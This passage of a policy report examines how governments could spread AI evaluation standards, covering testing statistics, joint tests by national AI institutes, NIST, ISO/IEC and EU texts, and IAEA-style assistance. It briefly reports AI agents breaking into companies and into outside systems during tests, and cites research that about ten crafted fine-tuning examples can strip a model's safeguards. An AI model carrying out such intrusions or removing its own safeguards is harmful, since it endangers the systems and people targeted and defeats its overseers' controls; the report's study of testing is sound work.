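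Some of that drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time. The questions also make models look less reliable than easy questions chosen at random would, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Still, the result shows that two testers could accurately describe the same model in very different ways, one as nearly perfect and the other as wrong on one family in seven.

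Chance affects a score most when there are few tries. If a model succeeds three times in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 tries, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%. The choice of questions adds uncertainty, because a score on one set is an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a technical report on this problem. NIST used results from 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to show how to estimate that wider accuracy, and how much of the variation comes from hard questions.

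### Open methods and secret questions

A tester's report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary of the network's guidance by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods among the things to record.

Publishing everything has two drawbacks. Test material on hacking or biological weapons could help the people it is meant to guard against. And if developers train a model on published questions, its score may rise without any gain in ability. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much transparency as possible, with testers withholding only sensitive details of this kind, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

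At least one NIST programme will grade models in selected areas on data available only to the programme, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions. Secret questions keep the scores meaningful for longer, but a government that doesn't have them can't repeat the test and has to trust whoever does.

### The institutes' network

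The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network took its present name when it shifted focus to the science of measurement, and the United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026. China and India are not members, and Kenya is the only member from Africa.

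Membership could grow to include Germany, whose National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute that would work with international partners toward common standards. But *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) noted in September that the institute's mandate and its relationship with other agencies were still open, and that four cities were competing to host it.

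The network's main practical work has been a series of joint tests, the first in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, with results published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States among the participants.

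Singapore led the part of the third test that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. A "pass" meant that the agent behaved safely. In a hacking test, a pass usually means that the agent broke in, so a standard has to define the term. The pass rate in English was about 40%. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other.

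These rates were far lower than in the earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, where the highest reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the institutes treated the gap only as a tentative sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

The results on scoring were more useful for a standard. Two further language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. The models disagreed with the reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. If two countries tested the same agent and only one relied on an automated judge, that country would tend to find the agent safer. In its 2026 guidance, the network therefore asks testers to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

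Britain led the other part, on hacking. Three institutes, from Britain, the EU and Australia, ran two openly available models on the same two benchmarks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office was one of the three. The institutes started from identical settings, with ten tries at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per try. Each institute then varied some of the settings.

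| What the institutes examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Double the token allowance | Almost no extra successes |
| More randomness in the answers | One model became less accurate, the other barely changed |
| A single different tool or prompt | No significant effect on overall success |
| Faults in the test software | Affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed |

The last row probably matters most, because a faulty test can make a model look weaker than it is. The tasks could still be solved another way, and UK AISI thought more capable models would probably have found one. The other results suggest that a standard could let testers choose some settings. But they come from two models and a few variations, and a more capable agent might have made good use of the larger allowance.

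At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the network identified eight points of agreement, including that testers should set clear objectives, report each evaluation separately and estimate uncertainty. They also listed five open questions, such as how flexible a report template should be and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have since published their own answers to three of the questions, but the network has not adopted them as common rules.

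The July 2026 guidance is narrower than the joint tests. It covers only existing tests that a computer can score, and leaves out agents, which were the subject of the whole third exercise. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It gives no advice on building a new test or interpreting the results. Members plan to work on agents next.

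Like an IAEA Safety Guide, the text mostly uses the word "should", but the network has no equivalent of the IAEA's Safety Requirements for it to support. Its intended readers are independent testers who work for businesses and governments, and no member government has to apply it.

### The ISO/IEC, NIST and EU texts

The most widely representative body in this field is a joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), in which each national delegation has an equal vote. Its members included Egypt, Brazil and India, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). By then the committee had published texts on terminology, neural network robustness and risk management, but Fort thought that standards for measuring and testing AI needed more work.

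Fort also described the process as slow, with revisions typically every five years, and noted that most of the standards are behind a paywall. Developers release new models far more often. A small ministry can read the IAEA's standards and the network's guidance for free, but it would have to buy most ISO/IEC texts before knowing whether they were useful. But voluntary ISO/IEC standards can become binding if a law refers to them, so governments have a well-established way to adopt them.

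Fort compared several possible groups for writing safety standards. A small group of like-minded governments could respond quickly and had plenty of expertise, but had little legitimacy in countries outside it. A worldwide group had more legitimacy but was slower and had less expertise. The network resembles the small group, although it includes Kenya. Its guidance could therefore be more up to date than an ISO/IEC standard but harder to present to other governments as an international consensus.

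American texts strongly influence the network's work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft, AI 800-2, for comment until 31 March 2026. The network based its guidance largely on that draft and was still citing it in July. NIST (2026) also wrote that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would use the network to advocate US interests. A country that adopts the network's guidance may therefore be adopting much American practice. Britain similarly helped write the IAEA standards that it later used as a benchmark.

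In August NIST (2026) announced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, which organisations can adapt to assess the real-world effects of many kinds of AI system. On 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a system helps people do something compared with ordinary means such as an internet search. ("SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence", now a heading on NIST's website.) An uplift study comes closer to the question Righetti raised, since it measures what people achieve with a model's help. But it is harder to run in a country with few specialists, because the testers need human participants and a comparison group.

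The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a firmer legal basis. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose a "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires these evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity.

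A test has internal validity if the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, such as the broken software in the network's hacking exercise. It has external validity if the result holds outside the test. It is reproducible if another tester can get the same result. These conditions apply to any hazard, but they leave many details open. For example, two developers could allow different numbers of attempts and both meet the conditions, provided each reported its choice and could defend it.

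| Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Computer-scored tests of language models | Completed July 2026; advice only |
| ISO/IEC standards | Terminology, robustness and risk management | Published by 2024; voluntary unless a law refers to them |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Benchmark tests | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of results | Published February 2026; voluntary |
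| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Real-world effects of AI systems | Announced August 2026; voluntary |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft; open for comment until 22 February 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary code under a binding law |

Testers also need access to the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model. The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. The White House completed it in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). So even governments with expert testers may need companies' permission to apply a standard before a model's release.

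### Help with testing

Some governments have helped others set up institutes. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten countries besides Britain now have bodies similar to UK AISI, often set up with British help. They name France and Japan, rich countries with many specialists of their own, which could probably have managed without that help.

The joint tests are also a form of assistance, though every participant contributes. In the third exercise, Kenya's representatives added new tasks and tools, translated material, checked the automated judge's verdicts in their own language and analysed records of the hacking tests. Staff who do this learn how a test works by running part of it. Governments outside the network can read the published report but don't get that experience.

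Almost anyone can get free evaluation software. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot both include many public benchmarks, and UK AISI has also released an Engineering Playbook. Non-profit organisations around the world have adopted UK AISI's tools. Such software could spread a common method, as the IAEA's RAIS+ might among radiation regulators. But users who kept the default settings would share the programmers' choices, which may not match any agreed standard.

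Running the software costs money. At the settings in the network's hacking exercise, which allowed ten tries per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per try, a set of 40 tasks could use a billion tokens. Somebody also has to read the records of failed tries to find out whether the model or the test was at fault. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to first identify the decision the result will inform, then run a light test and continue only if it finds something. That makes testing affordable for more governments, though a light test allows fewer attempts and is more likely to miss a rare success.

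### UNESCO's assessments and the UN's plans

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, has a Readiness Assessment Methodology that accompanies its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The methodology examines how well prepared a country is to use and govern AI, including its laws, skills and infrastructure. A government that completes the assessment may discover that it has no AI law, or nobody able to test a model, but it will not learn how any particular AI system performs.

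The assessment therefore has more in common with a country's profile in RASIMS than with an AI evaluation. It could lead to evaluation if a government responded to the findings by setting up a testing body. As with IAEA missions, a law passed after an assessment wouldn't necessarily result from it. UNESCO also has an Ethical Impact Assessment for examining how a particular AI system is likely to affect people. This is closer to evaluation, but it relies mainly on questions to the organisation using the system and doesn't specify how many times the system should attempt a task or how to score the attempts.

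The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity, and the Secretary-General has followed it with a report on voluntary ways to finance this work. In November 2025, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* described that report as exploring possible funding. The Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that favours a UN-centred system for governing AI. The resolution does not bind governments to pay, and any money would depend on donors. The Assembly has also created a scientific panel and a forum for governments to discuss AI, but neither provides testing.

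| Help | Does it include evaluation? |
|---|---|
| British help in setting up institutes | Yes, since testing models is their central task |
| The network's joint tests | Yes, for members |
| Inspect, Moonshot and the Engineering Playbook | Yes, but users need their own staff, computing and access to models |
| UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology | It assesses the country, not AI systems |
| UN capacity-building and financing plans | Not specifically |

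Donors could use the term "capacity-building" for university courses, computing time for local companies or a laboratory that tests models. Courses and computing time might eventually produce people who can evaluate AI, but they could just as easily produce people who build it. Donors who want their money to spread evaluation standards will have to pay for testing explicitly, including the staff who repeat the tests for each new model.

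## Would assistance spread AI evaluation standards without a treaty?

Assistance could probably spread a common way of testing AI among governments that already want to test it. Assistance would have little direct influence on the companies that build the most capable models, and almost none on models that anyone can download. A donor would have more influence by paying for something recipients need continuously, such as computing time, than by donating equipment once.

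### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Most people who want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA have its weapons inspections in mind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weak points of AI governance, calls the IAEA's safeguards the most frequently cited model for international control of AI. It argues that the comparison fails for AI capabilities, and that proposals that don't solve this problem would copy the agency's form "without its epistemic foundation", roughly its ability to find out what states are doing. This is a serious objection to inspections, but it matters less for assistance, because a government that asks for help with a test isn't trying to hide anything from the helper.

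*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Hatz reports no line of research on using assistance to spread safety standards.

A few works address related questions. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws on the IAEA's regulation of nuclear safety, and Law and Ho discuss the agency's dual task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing safety knowledge about complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.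 Governments that share AI tests for hacking or biological weapons would face a similar risk.

Hatz searched for English-language works about AI, so the review could have missed a study of nuclear assistance that never mentions AI. But three more detailed proposals also contain little about legislative help.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would harmonise national rules for the most capable models. The agency would grow out of the network of AI institutes and the AI summits. Only countries whose rules it had certified could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Belfield suggests that if the institutes agreed on the steps of an evaluation and wrote them into national rules, those steps would be a standard. This is close to how IAEA safety standards enter national law. Belfield compares such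 a standard to IAEA "safeguards" for assessing nuclear safety, but the agency's safeguards concern weapons, and its safety standards are separate.

Withholding chips from countries without approved rules would resemble the money-laundering blacklist more than a mission to help them draft laws. If governments responded as they did to the blacklist, they would pass laws fairly quickly but enforce them much less well.

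*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) says more about helping poorer countries. The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Gomes wants donors to fund pilot projects in public services and to build up national bodies that can evaluate models. Regional authorities would check compliance, and small countries would pool their experts. But the part of the plan modelled on the IAEA is again about inspection. Chips would produce signed records of large training runs, much as nuclear operators keep accounts of their material, and irregularities would lead to closer checks.

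The World Internet Conference comes closest to connecting the two subjects, because it credits the IAEA in its framework with combining inspections and technical assistance. But for the assistance it cites a convention on help after a nuclear accident, which has nothing to do with drafting laws. For long-term help with regulation and skills, it looks to the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization.

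These proposals rely on historical comparison and facts about computing. None compares governments that received regulatory assistance with governments that did not, so they can't show whether such assistance would spread a standard.

### Conditions for a transfer

In the nuclear cases, five conditions seem to have helped voluntary standards enter national law and stay useful there. These are inferences from a few countries, and no country's experience proves that any of the conditions is essential.

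| Condition | Nuclear record | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed text | Botswana had 105 sample articles to copy | Guidance on running some tests, but no sample regulations |
| Something recipients want and the helper controls | Radioactive sources bought through the IAEA | Computing power, mostly in the hands of companies |
| A regulator able to use the text | Lesotho had none seven years after its Act | Institutes in Britain and about ten other countries |
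| Repeated review | IRRS missions and follow-ups | Joint tests of models, but no similar review of regulators |
| Binding rules alongside | Transport rules and EU directives | The EU's AI Act, but no worldwide rule on testing |

The missing text might not be a great obstacle, since the IAEA also began without its own standards. Its 1960 measures used the ICRP's recommendations until it had them, and an AI donor could use the institutes' guidance in the same way. But the ICRP had already recommended dose limits, so a regulator could tell when a worker had received too much radiation, whereas the AI guidance gives no score at which a regulator should act. UK AISI has also said, in a statement quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, that evaluations can't certify that a model is safe. For now, a government could copy a requirement to test models and report the results, but it would have no passing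 score to copy.

A reporting duty would still be useful because AI regulators could collect comparable results before deciding what to allow, much as several African countries are measuring scan doses before they set benchmarks.

A donor could probably use computing power as an incentive, and would have most influence over governments that want to build or test their own AI systems. Training a large model or running long tests of an agent is still expensive. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of them offer the specialised chips that AI needs, according to research Gomes cites. Governments that only want a competent chatbot may not need a donor for long, because they can increasingly pay for one themselves. The cost of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

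A country also might not need its own testers. Engineers have to calibrate a radiotherapy machine on site, but copies of a model are identical, so a test in Singapore provides evidence about the same version in Lesotho. The World Internet Conference wants major economies to recognise one another's test results for high-risk uses. Poorer countries could rely on those results too.

This would work well for a hazard such as hacking, which depends mostly on the model's ability and the tools it has. It would work less well for a health chatbot that answers in Sesotho, because a model may behave differently in another language or when local software changes its instructions. Lesotho would also need an official to read the results, with the legal power to stop a ministry from using the system. Pooling experts, as Gomes suggests, would reduce the number of specialists each country needs, but each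 country would still need its own official with that power.

Reviewing the testers may be easier for AI than for radiation. Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and compare results without sending a dozen regulators abroad for two weeks. The joint tests have already revealed faulty software and automated judges that graded too leniently. But comparing results can't show whether a regulator acts on bad ones or is independent of the ministry that bought the system. IRRS missions examine regulators' powers and independence, and AI regulators would still need a separate review of both.

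Binding rules may matter less for getting a text into law than for keeping it current. Botswana is the best argument against needing them, because it adopted most of an IAEA text without a treaty that required it. But it then let its eye dose limit go out of date, while an EU deadline made Northern Ireland replace the same figure. Scholefield and colleagues want much stronger rules, in a treaty that would let a network of AI institutes pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Without a treaty, donors would need another way to keep national rules up to date, such as making further help conditional on updates.

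### A computing grant with an Article II clause

Suppose a UN fund grants a health ministry computing time to adapt an open-weight model for answering patients' questions about medicines. Governments have discussed similar ideas. Belfield reports that France's national AI commission proposed, as separate initiatives, a scheme to finance computing in developing countries and a world organisation to set binding AI standards. A clause modelled on the IAEA's assistance agreement would make applying the standards a condition of the funding.

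The clause could closely follow Article II of the IAEA's agreement. The government would have to apply the fund's evaluation standards, including later versions, to operations that use the computing time.

| System or activity | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The adapted model, on the fund's computers | Yes | Running it uses the grant |
| The same model, copied to the ministry's server | Unclear | The grant produced it but no longer runs it |
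| A commercial chatbot the ministry subscribes to | No | The ministry pays for it separately |
| A model that a private clinic downloads | No | It doesn't use the grant |
| A test of the commercial chatbot, on the fund's computers | The test only | The clause governs how the ministry tests, not whether it must |

The doubt about the copied model arises because computing time is used up and leaves only a file. A donated radiotherapy machine raises no such doubt, because hospital staff go on using it for years. The fund's lawyers would therefore have to add words such as "any system developed with the computing time" to the IAEA's clause.

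The ministry would first have to decide which failures matter, which for this system might be a wrong dose, a missed emergency or a leaked patient record. It couldn't rely on tests of the original model, because adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. In research that Gomes cites, as few as ten examples designed to compromise a model's safeguards were enough to do so, at a cost of less than $0.20. The ministry could also do this by accident through ordinary training.

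To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a hundred is dangerous, it would need to ask about 300 independent questions and find no dangerous answers. A model that gave dangerous answers 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The questions would also have to resemble those that patients ask, or the result would be weak evidence of how safe the model is in actual use.

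If a pharmacist took three minutes to check each answer, the 300 answers would take 15 hours. Testing in two languages would take 30 hours, and the ministry would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model. The computing for 300 short answers would cost very little. A fund that paid only for computing would therefore leave the ministry to find qualified people, whose time is scarcer.

The fund would have one advantage over the IAEA because it could supply computing time month by month and stop if the ministry failed to send its test results, whereas a donated machine belongs to the government. Article V of the IAEA's agreement requires the government to let experts provided by the agency use donated equipment when they need it for their duties. A similar clause could give outside testers access to the adapted model. But a ministry that had copied the model to its own server could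 keep using it after the fund stopped paying.

The clause would not cover most AI in the country. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and free software lets people run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Even the ministry's own staff might use other systems. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey did not measure how many employees break the rules, but it suggests that a grant condition would miss some everyday use.

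A donated radiotherapy machine could plausibly lead to a general radiation law, because a regulator can visit every similar machine in a small country, but no regulator could list every copy of every AI model. A health ministry with a trained testing team could more easily apply the fund's standards to all the AI systems it buys, since its purchasing office already handles those contracts. Private clinics and downloaded models would still need separate rules. A law that applied only to models trained with large amounts of computing power would not cover many of these either, a point Gomes makes about the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act.

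### Countries that build models but don't need aid

Conditions on computing grants can't bind the governments of the countries that produce the most capable models, because no development fund would support those countries and their governments would never apply. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI.

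The IAEA's assistance agreement has the same gap, but the gap matters more for AI. A radiation law in Botswana protects patients there whatever American law requires, but a criminal could use a model trained in the United States to attack a hospital in Botswana, and Botswana's testing rules would do little to prevent it. Assistance is therefore better suited to reducing risks from the systems a country uses itself, such as bad medical advice, than risks from other people's use of powerful models.

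Rich countries such as Britain and the United States adopted IAEA texts without help. They could adopt AI evaluation standards the same way, because both helped write the institutes' guidance and their officials already know it. But fear of terrorism probably did more than the IAEA text to prompt the American rules on radioactive sources. More importantly, unaided adoption shows that a standard can spread without assistance, which isn't evidence that assistance would reach the countries that matter most.

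China's experience partly weakens the original objection. The IAEA helped China with its nuclear law, which shows that technical advice can reach a powerful state that doesn't need money. But that advice came late, and China would have to trust whoever offered something similar on AI. China doesn't belong to the institutes' network, and Belfield thinks a new agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

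Laws in the countries that buy AI can also affect the companies that sell it. The EU's AI Act applies to developers outside Europe if they offer their models there, and few large companies would want to give up that market. A small country has much less influence, since a company could stop selling to it. Several countries that required the same test report would have more influence, especially if companies could prepare one report for all of them.

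Companies have their own reasons to want common rules. Belfield expects multinational AI companies to prefer some standardisation so that they don't have to supply the same information in a dozen different forms. Gomes makes a similar argument about chip manufacturers, and notes that 42 American states introduced AI bills in 2025 with quite different approaches. But fewer than 10% of the bills that researchers tracked became law, so companies may face fewer conflicting rules than they would if most bills passed.

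Drafting help could probably influence developers most through government purchasing contracts. A donor could help many governments adopt the same testing clause, much as the IAEA's sample regulations offered the same wording to many countries. The clause could specify the hazards to test, a minimum number of attempts and a single format for the results. Officials could add it to new contracts without waiting for parliament to pass an AI law. It would bind the seller, but only for that purchase.

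The method has two large gaps. A purchasing contract doesn't cover what a company does with a model before selling it, even though Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. It also can't impose conditions if there is no sale, as when a clinic downloads an open-weight model for free. Liability law could cover some of these cases. Gomes explains that under the EU's revised rules on defective products, a business that substantially modifies a product containing AI and puts it on the market can be liable as its manufacturer. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they also leave some cases uncovered.

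Control over chips would reach further than purchasing rules, because developers need new chips even for models they never sell. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so buyers have to keep replacing them.

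However, the countries that control the chip supply must be willing to refuse sales, and they are unlikely to withhold chips from their own companies. In May 2025, the American government withdrew a worldwide licensing rule for advanced chips, four months after issuing it. Gomes reports that in August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Smugglers also evade the controls. American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chip controls may still slow a developer down, but a plan that depends on them will work only if exporting governments put testing rules ahead of trade for many years.

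### Updating tests without rewriting the law

The IAEA replaced its 1996 Basic Safety Standards after 18 years, in 2014, but an AI benchmark can become outdated in about 18 months. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in August 2024. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a government had written the benchmark into a statute in 2025, developers might have had to keep reporting a score that no longer meant much.

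The comparison is a little unfair to AI standards because it compares one test with a whole body of rules. The institutes' advice to record settings and estimate uncertainty applies to any benchmark and would have outlasted SWE-bench Verified. Some parts of radiation rules also change more often than others. The duty to keep doses low is much older than the current dose limit for the eye.

A government could therefore put the lasting principles into law and leave the methods to guides, much as the IAEA advises for nuclear law. For the medicines chatbot, the division might look like this.

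| Level | Example | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A public body must test an AI system for foreseeable serious harm before using it, and an independent authority may stop its use | Parliament |
| Regulation | Health systems need a new test after every significant change, and the report must give the number of attempts and the uncertainty | A minister or the regulator |
| Guide | Use at least 300 questions, have a pharmacist check the answers, and use the current question set | Technical staff |

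The statute would have to give the guide some legal weight, or a ministry could ignore it. The statute could require a ministry either to follow the guide or to show that another method was at least as good. The IAEA's 1960 measures gave a similar choice to states that proposed their own standards.

The EU already separates a lasting duty from a number that needs revision. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its AI Act lets the EU's AI Office change the computing threshold for "systemic risk". They also describe a proposed treaty whose members would review their threshold at least once a year, and a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A large regulator might manage revisions that often, but a ministry with two specialists probably couldn't unless somebody else did most of the work.

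Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) recommended learning from the International Telecommunication Union, whose standards and regulations countries revise at radio conferences every three to four years. That schedule is much faster than the one for revising the Basic Safety Standards, but still too slow for a list of current AI tests. It might suit the middle level, such as the contents of a test report. The World Internet Conference also wants international bodies to review AI safety standards at fixed intervals, because negotiations between countries take years while models change within months or weeks.

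Updates could also be automatic. The assistance agreement already does this by referring to the current version of the agency's standards. If a grant or a national regulation referred to the latest guide in the same way, a new test could apply without a vote. But a parliament would then be accepting rules it hadn't seen, written by specialists whom its voters can't remove. Some constitutions restrict this kind of reference for that reason. A safer arrangement would let a new guide take effect after a few months unless the minister objected.

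Frequent changes to the guide may also make test results hard to compare, because one ministry could test a chatbot in January and another could test it in July with different questions. Regulators would have to record which version each test used, and sometimes run the old and new versions side by side.

All this makes AI standards harder to pass on through a single drafting mission. Even a good regulation written with an expert's help in 2026 might cite a test that was obsolete by 2028. A regulator with few staff might benefit more from regular notices of which tests had changed and why, with an amendment ready for the minister to sign.
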